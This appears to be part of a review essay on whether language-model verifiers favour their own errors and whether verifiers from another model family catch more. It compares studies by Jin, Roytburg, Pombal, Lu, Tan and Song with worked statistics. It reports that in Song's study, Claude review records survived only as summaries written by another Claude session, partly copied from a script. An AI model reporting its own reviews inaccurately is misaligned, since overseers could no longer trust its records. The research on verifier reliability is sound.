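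The 60% leaves out the 150 questions that A got wrong and B got right, where B would be most useful as a verifier. If B checked A's answers by solving each question itself, it would accept 30% of A's errors. The correlation of 0.29, like Eckhardt and Lee's model, counts two different wrong answers as a shared failure. The 10% leaves out errors that B makes on most attempts but not all of them.

The number of answer options also affects the comparison. If a question has only two, models that both get it wrong must give the same wrong answer. On a test made up of such questions, Kim and colleagues' measure would be 100% for every pair of models, however rarely both were wrong.

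A model's consistency with itself is different from its agreement with other models. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 50 answers per question from GPT-4.1 on hard science questions. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of the answers were the same, and in 48% of those cases the majority answer was wrong. A smaller comparison paired GPT with three sizes of Claude. The two smaller Claude models gave the same wrong answers as GPT more often than chance, but the largest did not clearly do so. This doesn't quite match the finding that better models make more similar mistakes.

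Most of these measures compare answers that models produced separately, so even a precise value of s would not be enough to determine how many of another model's errors a verifier would catch when shown them.

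## Does a model still favour its own errors when difficulty is controlled?

Suppose a verifier rejects 80% of wrong answers to questions it can solve and 30% of wrong answers to questions it can't, regardless of which model wrote them. All its own errors are on questions it can't solve, so it rejects 30% of them. If half of another model's errors are on questions the verifier can solve, it rejects 55% of that model's errors, the average of 80% and 30%. The verifier therefore misses its own errors more often than the other model's, by 25 percentage points, even though authorship has no effect on its verdicts.

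Zhou and colleagues found that false acceptance hardly changed with difficulty, but they measured difficulty by the average performance of 15 models. This example depends on whether one particular verifier can solve the question, and that verifier can fail on a question that most models answer correctly.

The remedy is to compare the two models' errors on the same questions. On questions that both models got wrong, the verifier in the example rejects 30% of each model's errors, so the excess disappears. Researchers have tried several controls of this kind on real models. The gap usually shrinks a lot but doesn't disappear, and the cause of the remaining gap is unclear.

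### Six models judge one another's errors

In Jin and colleagues' study, six models judged their own and one another's wrong answers to questions from five sets of medical images, without being told which model had written each one. They gave 122,364 verdicts on 20,394 wrong answers to 4,646 questions.

On average, more than four of the six models got each question wrong, so the matrix contains many cases in which a verifier judged both its own error and other models' errors on the same question.

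The researchers analysed the verdicts with a logistic regression, which predicts the odds that a verifier accepts an answer. The odds are the chance of acceptance divided by the chance of rejection, so a 75% chance gives odds of 3 (0.75 ÷ 0.25). The regression treats the logarithm of the odds as a sum of terms:

log odds of acceptance = verifier + generator + dataset + own answer + question + individual answer + question-and-verifier pair

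The verifier term accounts for some models accepting more answers than others. The generator term accounts for some models writing errors that all verifiers are more likely to accept, and the dataset term accounts for differences between the five sets of questions. The question and individual-answer terms account for differences between single questions and single answers. For example, if all six verifiers tend to accept a particular wrong answer, that answer's term is high.

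The term for question-and-verifier pairs addresses the problem in the opening example. It is high when one verifier accepts almost any answer to a certain question, perhaps because it can't make out the relevant part of the image. The own-answer term, which has a separate value for each verifier, applies only when the verifier wrote the answer. It measures the extra acceptance that the other terms don't explain.

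Jin and colleagues report the own-answer term as an odds ratio, the number that multiplies the odds of acceptance when the verifier wrote the answer. The six odds ratios ranged from 2.32 to 8.53, and all differed from 1 by far more than chance would explain. If a verifier accepts half of other models' errors, an odds ratio of 2.32 means it would accept 70% of its own, and one of 8.53 means it would accept 90%.

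However, the regression may not fully remove the effect of questions that a verifier can't solve. It treats the question-and-verifier terms as random variation, unrelated to whether the verifier wrote one of the answers. But a verifier has a wrong answer of its own only on questions it failed, where it is likely to be lenient. The regression estimates each term from only a few verdicts, so its estimate of the effect of authorship may include some of that leniency.

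In the opening example, the verifier accepts 70% of its own errors (odds of 2.33) and 45% of the other model's (odds of 0.82). An analysis that didn't control for the questions would give an odds ratio of 2.85, higher than the ratios for two of the six real verifiers. Leftover confounding could therefore explain much of the smaller ratios, but a ratio of 8.53 would need a much stronger confound. Repeating the regression on only the questions each verifier got wrong would remove most of this doubt.

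### Testing the same verifiers on right answers

If models simply prefer their own answers, they should favour their right answers as well as their wrong ones. Jin and colleagues tested this with 1,200 answers, half right and half wrong, with equal numbers from every combination of generator and dataset. All six verifiers judged every answer, again without being told which model had written it. The table shows how many percentage points more often verifiers accepted their own answers than other models' answers, after adjustment for differences between verifiers, generators and datasets.

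| Verifier | Odds ratio in the full matrix | Extra acceptance of own wrong answers | Extra acceptance of own right answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 18.7 | 4.8 | 13.9 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 5.8 | 12.9 | −7.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 14.0 | 13.1 | 0.8 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 18.1 | 8.1 | 10.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 36.0 | 10.0 | 26.0 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 13.0 | 14.0 | −1.0 |
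| Average | | 17.6 | 10.5 | 7.1 |

The average difference was 7.09 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.2 to 12.0. Jin and colleagues conclude that a verifier's general preference for its own answers can't fully explain the own-error excess. The evidence for individual verifiers is weak, though. None of the adjusted odds ratios comparing a verifier's preference on wrong answers with its preference on right ones was significant after correction for testing six verifiers. Gemma-4 accounts for much of the average difference, and the other five verifiers average only 3.3 points. MedGemma, which had the largest odds ratio in the full matrix, favoured its right answers as much as its wrong ones.

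The result also depends on whether the preference is measured in percentage points or odds. Suppose a verifier accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers and 85% of their right ones, and the odds of acceptance double when the answer is its own. It then accepts 75% of its own wrong answers and 92% of its own right ones. The increase is about 8 points larger for wrong answers, even though the odds doubled for both, because acceptance of right answers was already close to 100%. On the odds scale, which avoids this problem, only Gemma-4 and Lingshu showed a stronger preference for their own answers when these were wrong.

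However, a verifier may accept more of its own right answers without favouring itself. If it solves each question again, it will accept its own right answers but reject other models' right answers to questions it can't solve. Subtracting the preference for right answers may therefore remove too much. Jin and colleagues say that the matrix doesn't identify the cause of the excess, and mention shared blind spots and answer style as possible causes. The balanced test doesn't identify the cause either.

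### Swapping the judge's wrong answer for another model's

Roytburg and colleagues used a more direct control for difficulty. They re-examined four earlier studies in which a judge chose between its own answer and one from a reference model. When the judge's own answer was worse, the usual measure of harmful self-preference was how often the judge voted for it anyway. Roytburg and colleagues left the reference answer in place, replaced the judge's answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question, and had the judge vote again. The effect of authorship is then

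Δ = s(own inferior answer) − s(stand-in's inferior answer)

where s is the probability that the judge gives to voting for that answer over the reference answer, averaged over both orders of presentation. On a set of competition maths problems, for example, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of about 54% and the stand-ins' wrong answers about 34%, so Δ was 20 points. Where several models had failed the same question, the researchers averaged over them.

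Across 37,448 comparisons, this control removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. The table averages the published results over the judges tested on each dataset.

| Dataset | Votes for own inferior answer | Δ, in points | Judges with a significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 39.4% | 2.0 | 2 of 11 |
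| MBPP+ (short programs) | 32.7% | 4.4 | 7 of 11 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions) | 49.1% | 6.9 | 7 of 11 |
| QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 32.9% | −2.5 | 1 of 3 |
| AlpacaEval (open-ended requests) | 38.4% | 6.6 | 5 of 8 |
| German–English translation | 32.2% | 4.8 | 3 of 3 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 35.0% | 11.0 | 3 of 3 |
| CNN/DailyMail and XSum (news summaries) | 48.3% | −20.7 | 0 of 4 |

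The large negative result for summaries may come from the choice of stand-ins. The stand-ins for GPT-4 included DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, both released much later. A summary from one of these models could be worse than the reference but still better than GPT-4's.

The 89.6% figure also depends on what the original measure counted as self-preference. It included every vote for the judge's own inferior answer, so a judge choosing at random would have scored 50% without favouring anyone. Jin and colleagues' measure, by contrast, is already the difference between how often verifiers accept their own errors and how often they accept other models' errors. The verifiers accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers, and the excess in the balanced test was 17.6 points. If the study had counted all of those acceptances as self-preference and then applied a control, about three quarters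 of the measured self-preference would have disappeared. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different samples, but it makes the studies look less contradictory.

### The effect that remains in larger models

The effect was often largest in the more capable judges. Qwen2.5-72B favoured its own wrong answers by 20.0 points on maths, 19.3 on knowledge questions and 10.3 on programs. Llama-3.3-70B favoured its own by 23.3 points on knowledge questions and 9.0 on programs, but showed no effect on maths. These figures are based on few cases because strong models make few errors, and Qwen2.5-72B's maths result comes from only 20 wrong answers.

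One possible reason is that a strong judge's stand-ins tend to be weaker models, whose mistakes are easier to see. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by keeping only the two stand-ins closest to the judge in accuracy. In a separate check, they kept only stand-ins that had reached the same wrong final answer as the judge. Both checks averaged the results over maths, programs and knowledge questions. Three of the eleven judges showed a clear effect with all stand-ins or with identical wrong answers:

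| Judge | Δ with all stand-ins | Δ with the two closest in accuracy | Δ with the same wrong final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 11.6 | 3.9 | 11.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12.8 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.4 | 2.1 | 13.5 |

Matching for accuracy reduced the effect in all three judges, and in two of them the remaining effect was too small to distinguish from zero. So the weakness of the stand-ins probably explains part of the original effect.

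The last column tells us more about the cause. When the judge and the stand-in have reached the same wrong answer, only their reasoning and wording differ. A judge that overlooks a mistake should overlook it in both versions, so Δ should be zero. In these three models it was 8 to 14 points, which looks more like a preference for their own reasoning or style than blindness to a mistake. But two solutions can reach the same wrong answer by different routes, and one route may contain a more obvious flaw. The other eight judges showed no preference for their own version, and several slightly favoured the stand-in's.

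Not all capable models prefer their own style, either. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between answers to open-ended requests, using only pairs that two outside models had scored nearly equally. They measured how often each judge chose its own answer in both orders of presentation, and subtracted how often it chose a given answer when both came from other models. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them, and three were close to neutral. The results ranged from +31 points for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −23 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

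These numbers measure preference between answers of similar quality, not missed errors. The method also doesn't check how other judges rate the same answers, so if every judge scores LongCat's style highly, LongCat will appear to favour itself. Jin and colleagues' regression accounts for this with its generator term, but Yang and colleagues' subtraction and swapping in a stand-in do not.

### Single verdicts on text

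One of the two main studies used single verdicts on images, and the other used choices between written answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used single verdicts, as the first did, but on text. Twelve models wrote answers, and every model then judged whether each answer met a stated criterion. For computer programs, the criterion was passing a test case. The judging model had to say whether the program would pass, and running the program showed whether it did.

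Pombal and colleagues divide a verifier's false acceptance rate on its own work by its average rate on work from other model families, so a ratio of 1 means no excess. The results for programs varied widely:

| Verifier | Own failed tests accepted | Other families' failed tests accepted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
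| Qwen3-235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 |

On a set of simple instructions, such as writing a reply without commas, the excess was much smaller and was clear for only two of the twelve verifiers.

GPT-5 was also the best programmer of the twelve, so its failures may simply be harder to spot. About 65% of its failed tests were in programs that the twelve verifiers found hard to judge, compared with 19% for Gemma 3 4B. Pombal and colleagues therefore grouped the programs into bands by how accurately the twelve verifiers had judged them, and compared failures within each band. GPT-5's ratio ranged from about 7 to 15 in three of the bands, and Claude Sonnet's stayed between 1.3 and 2.8. GPT-oss-120B showed no clear excess in one of the hard bands, where its ratio fell to 1.1.

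Sorting this way only partly controls for ability. Most of the verifiers were weaker than GPT-5, so a bug they missed might still be obvious to GPT-5. If GPT-5 easily found such bugs in other models' programs, its ratio would stay high even within a band.

Another of their controls comes closer to solving the problem. With GPT-5 as the verifier, they compared its verdicts on its own programs with its verdicts on those of one other strong model at a time, using only tests that both models had failed. GPT-5 was 7.1 times as likely to accept its own failure as GPT-oss-120B's, 5.5 times as likely as Claude Sonnet's and 12.3 times as likely as Qwen3-235B's. The opening example can't explain these ratios, because GPT-5 had failed every test in the comparison.

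Each of these comparisons used only 209 to 247 tests. A single bug can make a program fail many tests, but the confidence intervals treat every test as independent, so they are probably too narrow. Pombal and colleagues report this comparison only for GPT-5. Without Claude Sonnet's verdicts on the same programs, we can't tell whether GPT-5's bugs were hard for GPT-5 in particular to catch or hard for any verifier.

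On medical conversations, the same control gave GPT-5 much lower ratios, between 1.3 and 1.5. These conversations had no objective ground truth, so a majority vote of five models was used instead. Comparing each verifier's own answers with those of generators of similar quality lowered GPT-5's ratio from 1.54 to 1.38, and seven of the twelve verifiers had ratios below 1. An own-error excess therefore isn't a general property of strong models and depends heavily on the task.

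One result suggests that self-preference is the cause. The researchers asked nine open models whether they had written each answer. Among a verifier's own programs, the ratio was 1.88 for those it recognised and 0.72 for those it didn't. This doesn't prove that recognition caused the leniency, since a model may be more likely to claim a program that looks right to it.

### Why the two main results can both be right

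Jin and colleagues found that every verifier favoured its own errors, while Roytburg and colleagues found that most self-preference disappears when difficulty is controlled. Both results could hold for several reasons besides the different starting points of their measures.

In a pairwise choice, the judge sees a better answer beside the wrong one and can use the difference between them to work out what to check, much as in MirageCheck. So a model can pass a pairwise test on errors it would miss when judging the wrong answer alone.

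The pairwise judges also voted without writing out their reasoning, so on maths they had little chance to solve the problem again and repeat their mistake. This may be why the effect of authorship was smaller on maths than on knowledge questions, where a model can recall its earlier answer at once. But when five of the judges reasoned before voting, the effect rose in only three of them on maths, and it fell in all five on knowledge questions.

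Images may also help explain the different results. When Jin and colleagues' models solved a question again, they usually repeated their error or gave an answer compatible with it, perhaps because they misread the image the same way each time. A written solution gives a verifier steps to inspect, and these may contain a visible mistake. Model size is a less likely explanation, because all of Jin and colleagues' models were small, and small models were the ones that showed little or no effect in Roytburg and colleagues' study.

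The two controls also account for different things. Jin and colleagues control for how convincing each answer is to all verifiers, but only partly for questions that one particular verifier can't judge. Roytburg and colleagues remove the effect of such questions by keeping the question the same, but they don't show the judge's wrong answer to other judges, so an answer that would convince any judge can look like self-preference.

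Using a stand-in can also hide a real blind spot. If the stand-in made the same mistake as the judge, the judge will overlook both, and the subtraction will cancel the effect. Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. At that rate, a blind spot that raised a judge's acceptance of the particular mistake it had made by 20 percentage points would appear as only 8 points.

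### Failing to judge a question and missing one mistake

A model can miss more of its own errors than other models' errors either because it cannot judge the question at all or because it accepts one particular wrong answer. Neither main study distinguishes these two causes, so what follows is an inference from their designs.

A verifier that can't interpret the offer in the razor question at all may accept any plausible wrong price, and it needs to be more capable. If the verifier only leaves out the free pack, any model that includes it could help, even a weaker one.

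Comparing errors on the same question removes the effect of a judge's difficulty with that question, because the difficulty affects both wrong answers equally. The large drop that Roytburg and colleagues found therefore suggests that most votes for a judge's own inferior answer occur because the judge has trouble with the question. They also measured how uncertain each vote was. Judges that were uncertain about their own answers tended to be about as uncertain about the stand-ins' answers.

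If most of the remaining effect came from judges failing to spot particular mistakes, Δ should shrink when the stand-in has the same wrong answer as the judge. With these stand-ins, Δ was lower than with all stand-ins for five of the eleven judges and higher for six, so there is no sign of this pattern. However, the two sets of stand-ins covered different questions, and noise could hide a small effect.

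Blindness to particular mistakes could explain more of Jin and colleagues' results. Their regression at least partly controls for leniency towards a whole question, and a large excess remains. But they don't report whether verifiers were more lenient towards other models' answers that contained the same mistake as their own. The excess could therefore come from the mistake, from familiar wording or from leniency towards the question that the regression didn't remove.

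### An experiment that would separate the causes

A decisive experiment would use only questions that two models both got wrong. The foil experiment with Gemma 3 came close, but it included many questions that Gemma could answer.

In one half of the experiment, the two models have made different mistakes, J's mistake A and K's mistake B. A third model rewrites both answers in the same style. J and K then judge each answer separately in a fresh context, without knowing who wrote it. The effect of sharing a mistake is

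own-mistake effect = ½ × [(J's acceptance of A − J's acceptance of B) + (K's acceptance of B − K's acceptance of A)]

Suppose A is the more convincing mistake, so both models accept A 80% of the time and B 50% of the time. The two brackets are +30 and −30 points, and the effect is zero. Now suppose J still accepts A 80% of the time and B 50%, but K accepts A 60% and B 70%. The brackets are +30 and +10 points, and the effect is 20 points. A model's general tendency to accept answers also cancels out, because each bracket compares two verdicts by the same model.

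In the other half, J and K have made the same mistake, and each answer keeps its author's wording. Any tendency of both models to favour their own version must then come from the wording or reasoning. The possible causes predict different results:

| Cause of the excess | Different mistakes, rewritten in one style | Same mistake, original wording |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier can't judge the question | No own-mistake effect | No preference for its own version |
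| The verifier misses its own kind of mistake | An own-mistake effect | No preference for its own version |
| The verifier favours its own wording | No own-mistake effect | A preference for its own version |

More than one cause may be at work, in which case the two halves would show how much each contributes.

Only the rewritten answers in this experiment would need new verdicts. Jin and colleagues have already had all six verifiers judge every wrong answer to each question, and in their re-solving test they classified whether two answers expressed the same error. They could sort the matrix of verdicts in the same way and calculate the own-mistake effect for all 15 pairs of models.

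## Does a verifier from another model family catch more errors?

Whatever makes a model miss its own errors more often than other models' errors, a developer can try to avoid the problem by having a different model check the answers. Several studies report that this works, but the checking model is often also stronger, and a stronger model may catch more errors regardless of its family.

### How much a verifier adds

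Suppose a generator answers 60% of questions correctly and a verifier accepts 90% of right answers. Out of 100 answers, 60 are right, and the verifier accepts 54 of them. If its false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts, is 40%, it also accepts 16 of the 40 wrong answers. Then 54 of the 70 accepted answers are right, or 77%. The verifier gain is the increase from 60% to 77%, about 17 percentage points. If the false acceptance rate is 70%, the verifier accepts 28 wrong answers, 66% of the accepted answers are right, and the gain is about 6 points.

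If the generator accepts 70% of its own errors and another model accepts only 40% of them, using the other model as the verifier improves the result by about 11 points, as long as it accepts as many correct answers as the generator does.

In general, if the generator's accuracy is p and the verifier accepts a share a of right answers and a share f of wrong ones, then

verifier gain = pa ÷ (pa + (1 − p)f) − p

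For a given generator, the gain depends only on the ratio of a, the share of right answers the verifier accepts, to f, the share of wrong answers it accepts. A verifier that accepts 9% of right answers and 4% of wrong ones has the same 17-point gain as one that accepts 90% and 40%, but the first verifier rejects 93 of every 100 answers. The gain also can't exceed the generator's error rate, so it is at most 5 points for a generator that is already 95% accurate.

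Lu and colleagues proposed verifier gain to predict the results of rejection sampling, in which a generator keeps trying until the verifier accepts an answer. They tested it on 144 generator-verifier pairs, allowing up to ten attempts per question. Pairs with a higher predicted gain tended to improve more.

The prediction assumes that the generator has some chance of solving each question. Suppose instead that it always solves 60 of the 100 questions and always fails the other 40. More attempts can't produce a right answer to those 40, and they give the verifier more chances to accept a wrong one. Accuracy stays at 60%, even though the formula gives a gain of 17 points. For a generator with many self-consistent errors, verifier gain still describes how far to trust an accepted answer, but it overstates how much resampling can improve accuracy.

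### Thirty-seven models in both roles

Lu and colleagues tested 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The main comparisons used 21 of them, from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 series, and each model served as both generator and verifier. The nine tasks were school maths, competition maths, common sense, graduate-level science, two sets of general knowledge questions, Sudoku, matrix multiplication, and 3SAT, a logic puzzle in which the solver looks for true or false values that satisfy a list of conditions. Verifiers wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

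Self-verification gave the smallest gains, same-family verification gave slightly larger ones, and cross-family verification gave the largest. Models that were better at answering didn't gain more from self-verification. They accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family than weaker models did, but slightly fewer from other families.

These averages combine models of different ability, which can make cross-family verification look better even if family has no effect. For example, a strong model might answer 90% of questions correctly and, as a verifier, accept 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. A weak model from another family might answer 40% correctly and accept 70% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. Each verifier's acceptance rates are the same for its own answers as for the other model's.

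| Generator | Verifier | Accuracy of all answers | Accuracy of accepted answers | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong (itself) | 90% | 97.7% | 7.7 |
| Weak | Weak (itself) | 40% | 48.3% | 8.3 |
| Weak | Strong | 40% | 76.0% | 36.0 |
| Strong | Weak | 90% | 92.6% | 2.6 |

Self-verification gains 8.0 points on average, and cross-family verification gains 19.3. All of the advantage comes from the strong model checking the weak one. A developer who uses the strong model as the generator would do worse by switching to a verifier from the other family.

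Model ability could also explain the split in false acceptance. Zhou and colleagues found that nearly all verifiers catch a smaller share of errors when the generator is stronger. A stronger model that checks its own answers is also checking a stronger generator, but when it checks other families, it faces much the same mix of generators as a weaker verifier would.

Same-family pairs also include models of different sizes, so the comparison between same-family and cross-family verification is fairer, though still not equal. The other Qwen3 models are strong generators for their size, so the errors a Qwen3 verifier checks are more convincing when they come from its own family.

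The family labels may also bias the comparison, but in the opposite direction. All four DeepSeek models in the study are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its R1 model. Lu and colleagues count a DeepSeek model checking a Qwen2.5 model as cross-family, although the two share much of their training. If shared training makes verifiers more lenient, this labeling would understate the advantage of using a verifier from another family.

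Lu and colleagues held the verifier fixed and averaged over generators, but a developer usually has a generator and needs to choose a verifier. The researchers could use the same verdicts to inform that choice by comparing, for each generator, equally accurate verifiers from inside and outside its family.

### Similar solutions and similar ability

If a verifier is lenient towards answers that resemble its own, it should be lenient towards them even when they come from a model of a different family. Lu and colleagues tested this with the three smallest models from each of the four series. They converted every solution into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured the average similarity between two models' solutions to the same problems.

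Verifiers accepted more of the generator's wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more similar, both within and across families. Across families, verifier gain also fell as similarity rose, but within families the gains were too small to show a clear trend.

But similarity may partly reflect ability. Two strong reasoning models will write long solutions and often reach the same right answer, so their solutions will look alike. Their errors will also be hard to catch, because both are strong generators. High similarity and high false acceptance could then occur together even if similarity itself did not make a verifier more likely to accept a wrong solution.

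A second measure of similarity partly addresses this objection. Lu and colleagues calculated the probability each verifier assigned to each generator's solutions, then subtracted the generator's average across all verifiers. This removes most of the differences between generators, so the analysis mainly compares verifiers checking the same generator's solutions. False acceptance still rose with similarity, twice as steeply across families as within them. Gain fell with similarity across families but rose very slightly within them.

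Generator strength is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. The analysis covers only the smaller models and doesn't adjust for verifier strength, which could still be part of the explanation.

### Models that check their work while answering

Lu and colleagues also compared the base versions of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, trained only to predict text, with the post-trained versions, whose further training included reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. Post-training raised answer accuracy by 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. It made both series accept more of their own wrong answers and reduced their gain from self-verification, but it increased the gain from using them to verify other families' answers, especially for Qwen3.

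One reading is that post-training strengthens a model's bias towards its own way of reasoning. However, when a model checks its own answers, post-training improves the generator as well as the verifier, so there are fewer errors left to remove and they are probably more convincing. In the cross-family comparison, only the verifier improves.

Lu and colleagues suggest another explanation, which doesn't depend on bias. Reasoning models often check their work before they give an answer, so fewer errors remain for a separate check to find. They searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "that's wrong". These phrases appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

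Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong on its first pass and can recognise half of those errors. If it doesn't check while answering, a later check will catch 20 of the 40. If it does check while answering, and corrects the 20 it recognises, a later check will catch none of the remaining 20. Its false acceptance rate is then 100% instead of 50%, even though it is no worse at recognising errors. Checking while answering has also raised its accuracy as a generator from 60% to 80%.

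On this account, another model has an advantage because the remaining errors have already got past the generator's own checks, while no other model has checked them. The generator would still miss its own errors more often than other models' errors, and a second model could still help, but this would not be evidence that the generator favours its own output.

The phrase counts are weak support for this. A model may write "wait" without finding or fixing an error. The comparison also rests on four model series, and the two that check themselves most are also the most accurate. A better test would be to prevent one model from checking its work while it answers, then measure whether it gains more from a separate check.

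### Tasks where checking is easier than solving

Verifiers helped most on 3SAT, Sudoku, grade-school maths and competition maths. A 3SAT puzzle or a Sudoku can take a long search to solve, but a proposed solution can be checked by going through the conditions or the rows, columns and boxes. Verifiers helped less on matrix multiplication, which has no such obvious shortcut for checking.

Gains were also lower on general knowledge, common sense and science questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it.

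Self-verification added little on any task, even those where checking is easier. Same-family and cross-family verification tended to help more on tasks that were easier for the models to solve. So a different verifier probably helps most when the task is within its ability and the answer can be checked without solving the problem again.

### Reading a second model's internal activity

A verifier's written verdict may leave out information that its internal activity contains. Tan and colleagues use that activity in their cross-model probe, which they designed to catch self-consistent errors. They train one classifier on the generator's activity and another on the activity of a second model that reads the same question and answer. The final score is a weighted average:

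error score = (1 − λ) × generator's classifier + λ × second model's classifier

The researchers choose the weight, λ, that works best on a separate set of examples. If λ is 0, the second model has no influence, and if it is 1, only the second model counts.

Adding the second model improved detection of self-consistent errors for all four generators on both datasets. When the researchers trained and tested the classifiers on the same dataset, AUROC rose by 0.015 to 0.082.

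Most of these tests used a second model that was larger than the generator. Tan and colleagues separated the effect of size from that of family in one smaller comparison, using Qwen2.5-7B's answers to science questions. The classifier that used Qwen2.5-7B's own activity scored 0.825.

| Second model | Series | Second model alone | Combined with the generator | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Same | 0.813 | 0.836 | 0.25 |
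| Llama 3.2 3B | Different | 0.813 | 0.845 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Same | 0.869 | 0.869 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Different | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.85 |

At similar sizes, the model from the other series raised the combined score by about 0.01 more than the one from the same series. Moving from 3 billion to about 70 billion parameters raised it by more than 0.03 in either series, about three times the gain from switching series.

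The family effect is even smaller when the second model is scored alone. Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5-3B were level, and Llama led by 0.005 among the large models. Llama 3.2 3B added more to the combination than Qwen2.5-3B because its information overlapped less with the generator's. With Qwen2.5-72B, the best λ was 1, which means the generator's own activity added nothing useful.

This result comes from one generator on one dataset, and Tan and colleagues don't report uncertainty for differences small enough to be noise. The method also needs examples with known answers to train the classifiers, and it doesn't show what verdicts the models would give if asked.

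Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, use a simpler signal that needs no training. They measure how improbable the words of an answer are according to a second model. For example, if Llama wrongly writes that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, Qwen may give "1942" a low probability even though Llama gave it a high one. On MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, this signal had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the generator's own uncertainty.

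Gorbett and Jana found no relation on MMLU between the strength of the signal and how much more accurate the second model was than the first. They conclude that the result comes from differences between the models, not from the second model's greater ability. On trivia questions, however, a stronger second model did help.

In their published examples, though, a second model from another family did no better than one from the same family. With Llama 3 1B as the generator, they tried both Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B as the second model. Llama 3 8B gave the better signal on MMLU (0.82 against 0.79) and on trivia without supporting text (0.94 against 0.74). The two were equal on grade-school maths, although Qwen solved 90% of those problems and Llama 3 8B only 61%. A model from the generator's own family can evidently be a useful verifier if it is better than the generator.

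### One review by the same model and one by another

A second review usually finds something that the first one missed, even if the same model does both. So to show that using a different model helps, a study has to compare a second review by a different model with a second review by the same model. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) makes this comparison.

Song used 30 pieces of work written by Claude Opus 4.6: ten short Python programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, such as a wrong fact, a contradiction or a missing function, making 150 in all. Claude reviewed the work in four ways, including in a fresh session. Three outside models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, reviewed it with and without the original request. Each piece was reviewed three times under each of these ten conditions, for 900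 reviews in total.

The main comparison counts the planted errors that at least one of two reviewers found. Every reviewer worked in a fresh session and saw only the finished work.

| Two reviews | Work compared | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and Claude | All 30 pieces | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | All 30 pieces | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 | 29 pieces | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |
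| Claude and GPT-5.4 | The same 29 pieces | 82 of 145 (56.6%) |

A Claude review and a GPT-5.4 review together found 14 percentage points more of the errors than two Claude reviews, a statistically significant difference. But the mixed pair found only 4.1 points more than two GPT-5.4 reviews (95% confidence interval −2.1 to 10.3), so GPT-5.4 may just be the better reviewer. In the run that Song used for the main comparison, one GPT-5.4 review found 64 errors, as many as two Claude reviews together.

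The results for weaker models from other companies support the same conclusion. A single review by Gemini 2.5 Flash found 20% to 24% of the errors on average, fewer than the 27% that Claude found in a fresh session, so using another company's model didn't make up for using a weaker reviewer.

There was some sign that different models find different errors. Two Claude reviews shared 52% of the errors that either found, compared with 46% for Claude and GPT-5.4 and 37% for Claude and Gemini Flash. However, overlap can also be lower because one reviewer found fewer errors. On tutorials, every outside condition scored higher than every Claude condition, but on code, Claude in a fresh session did best.

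Chance also affected the headline figures. Claude's three runs in fresh sessions found 56, 37 and 29 errors in the same work. Depending on which runs are combined, two Claude reviews found 30.0% to 42.7% of the errors, and the mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7%. The published comparison uses the highest figure for each type of pair.

### Doubts about the records and the errors

Song is the study's only author, and the pieces of work, the planted errors and the Claude reviews all come from Song's earlier papers. An audit for the new paper found that Claude's 360 reviews survive only as summaries that another Claude session wrote into files, without the original output. In one run of 30 reviews, 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the program that created the files. Song couldn't confirm that those reviews were real and excluded the run, along with 14 failed reviews by outside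 models, but the remaining Claude records are also unverified.

Excluding the doubtful run also weakens Song's earlier result in *Cross-Context Review*. Claude's reviews in a fresh session then no longer score significantly higher than its reviews in the original conversation.

The scoring may also have put Claude at a disadvantage. A program matched each review to a Korean list of the planted errors, partly by shared keywords. In the run used for the main comparison, 20 of Claude's 30 reviews were in English, while most of the other models' were in Korean. GPT-5.4 ran as an agent that could read files in its working directory, and Song has no record of which directory that was. Its reviews never mention the answer key, but it may still have had access to it.

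Even with perfect records, planted errors couldn't show whether Claude misses its own mistakes. According to Song's logs, Claude wrote these errors, but it wrote them on purpose and therefore knew they were wrong. Song's scoring also treats any finding outside the list of planted errors as a false alarm, so a reviewer would have lost points for catching a mistake Claude had made by accident.

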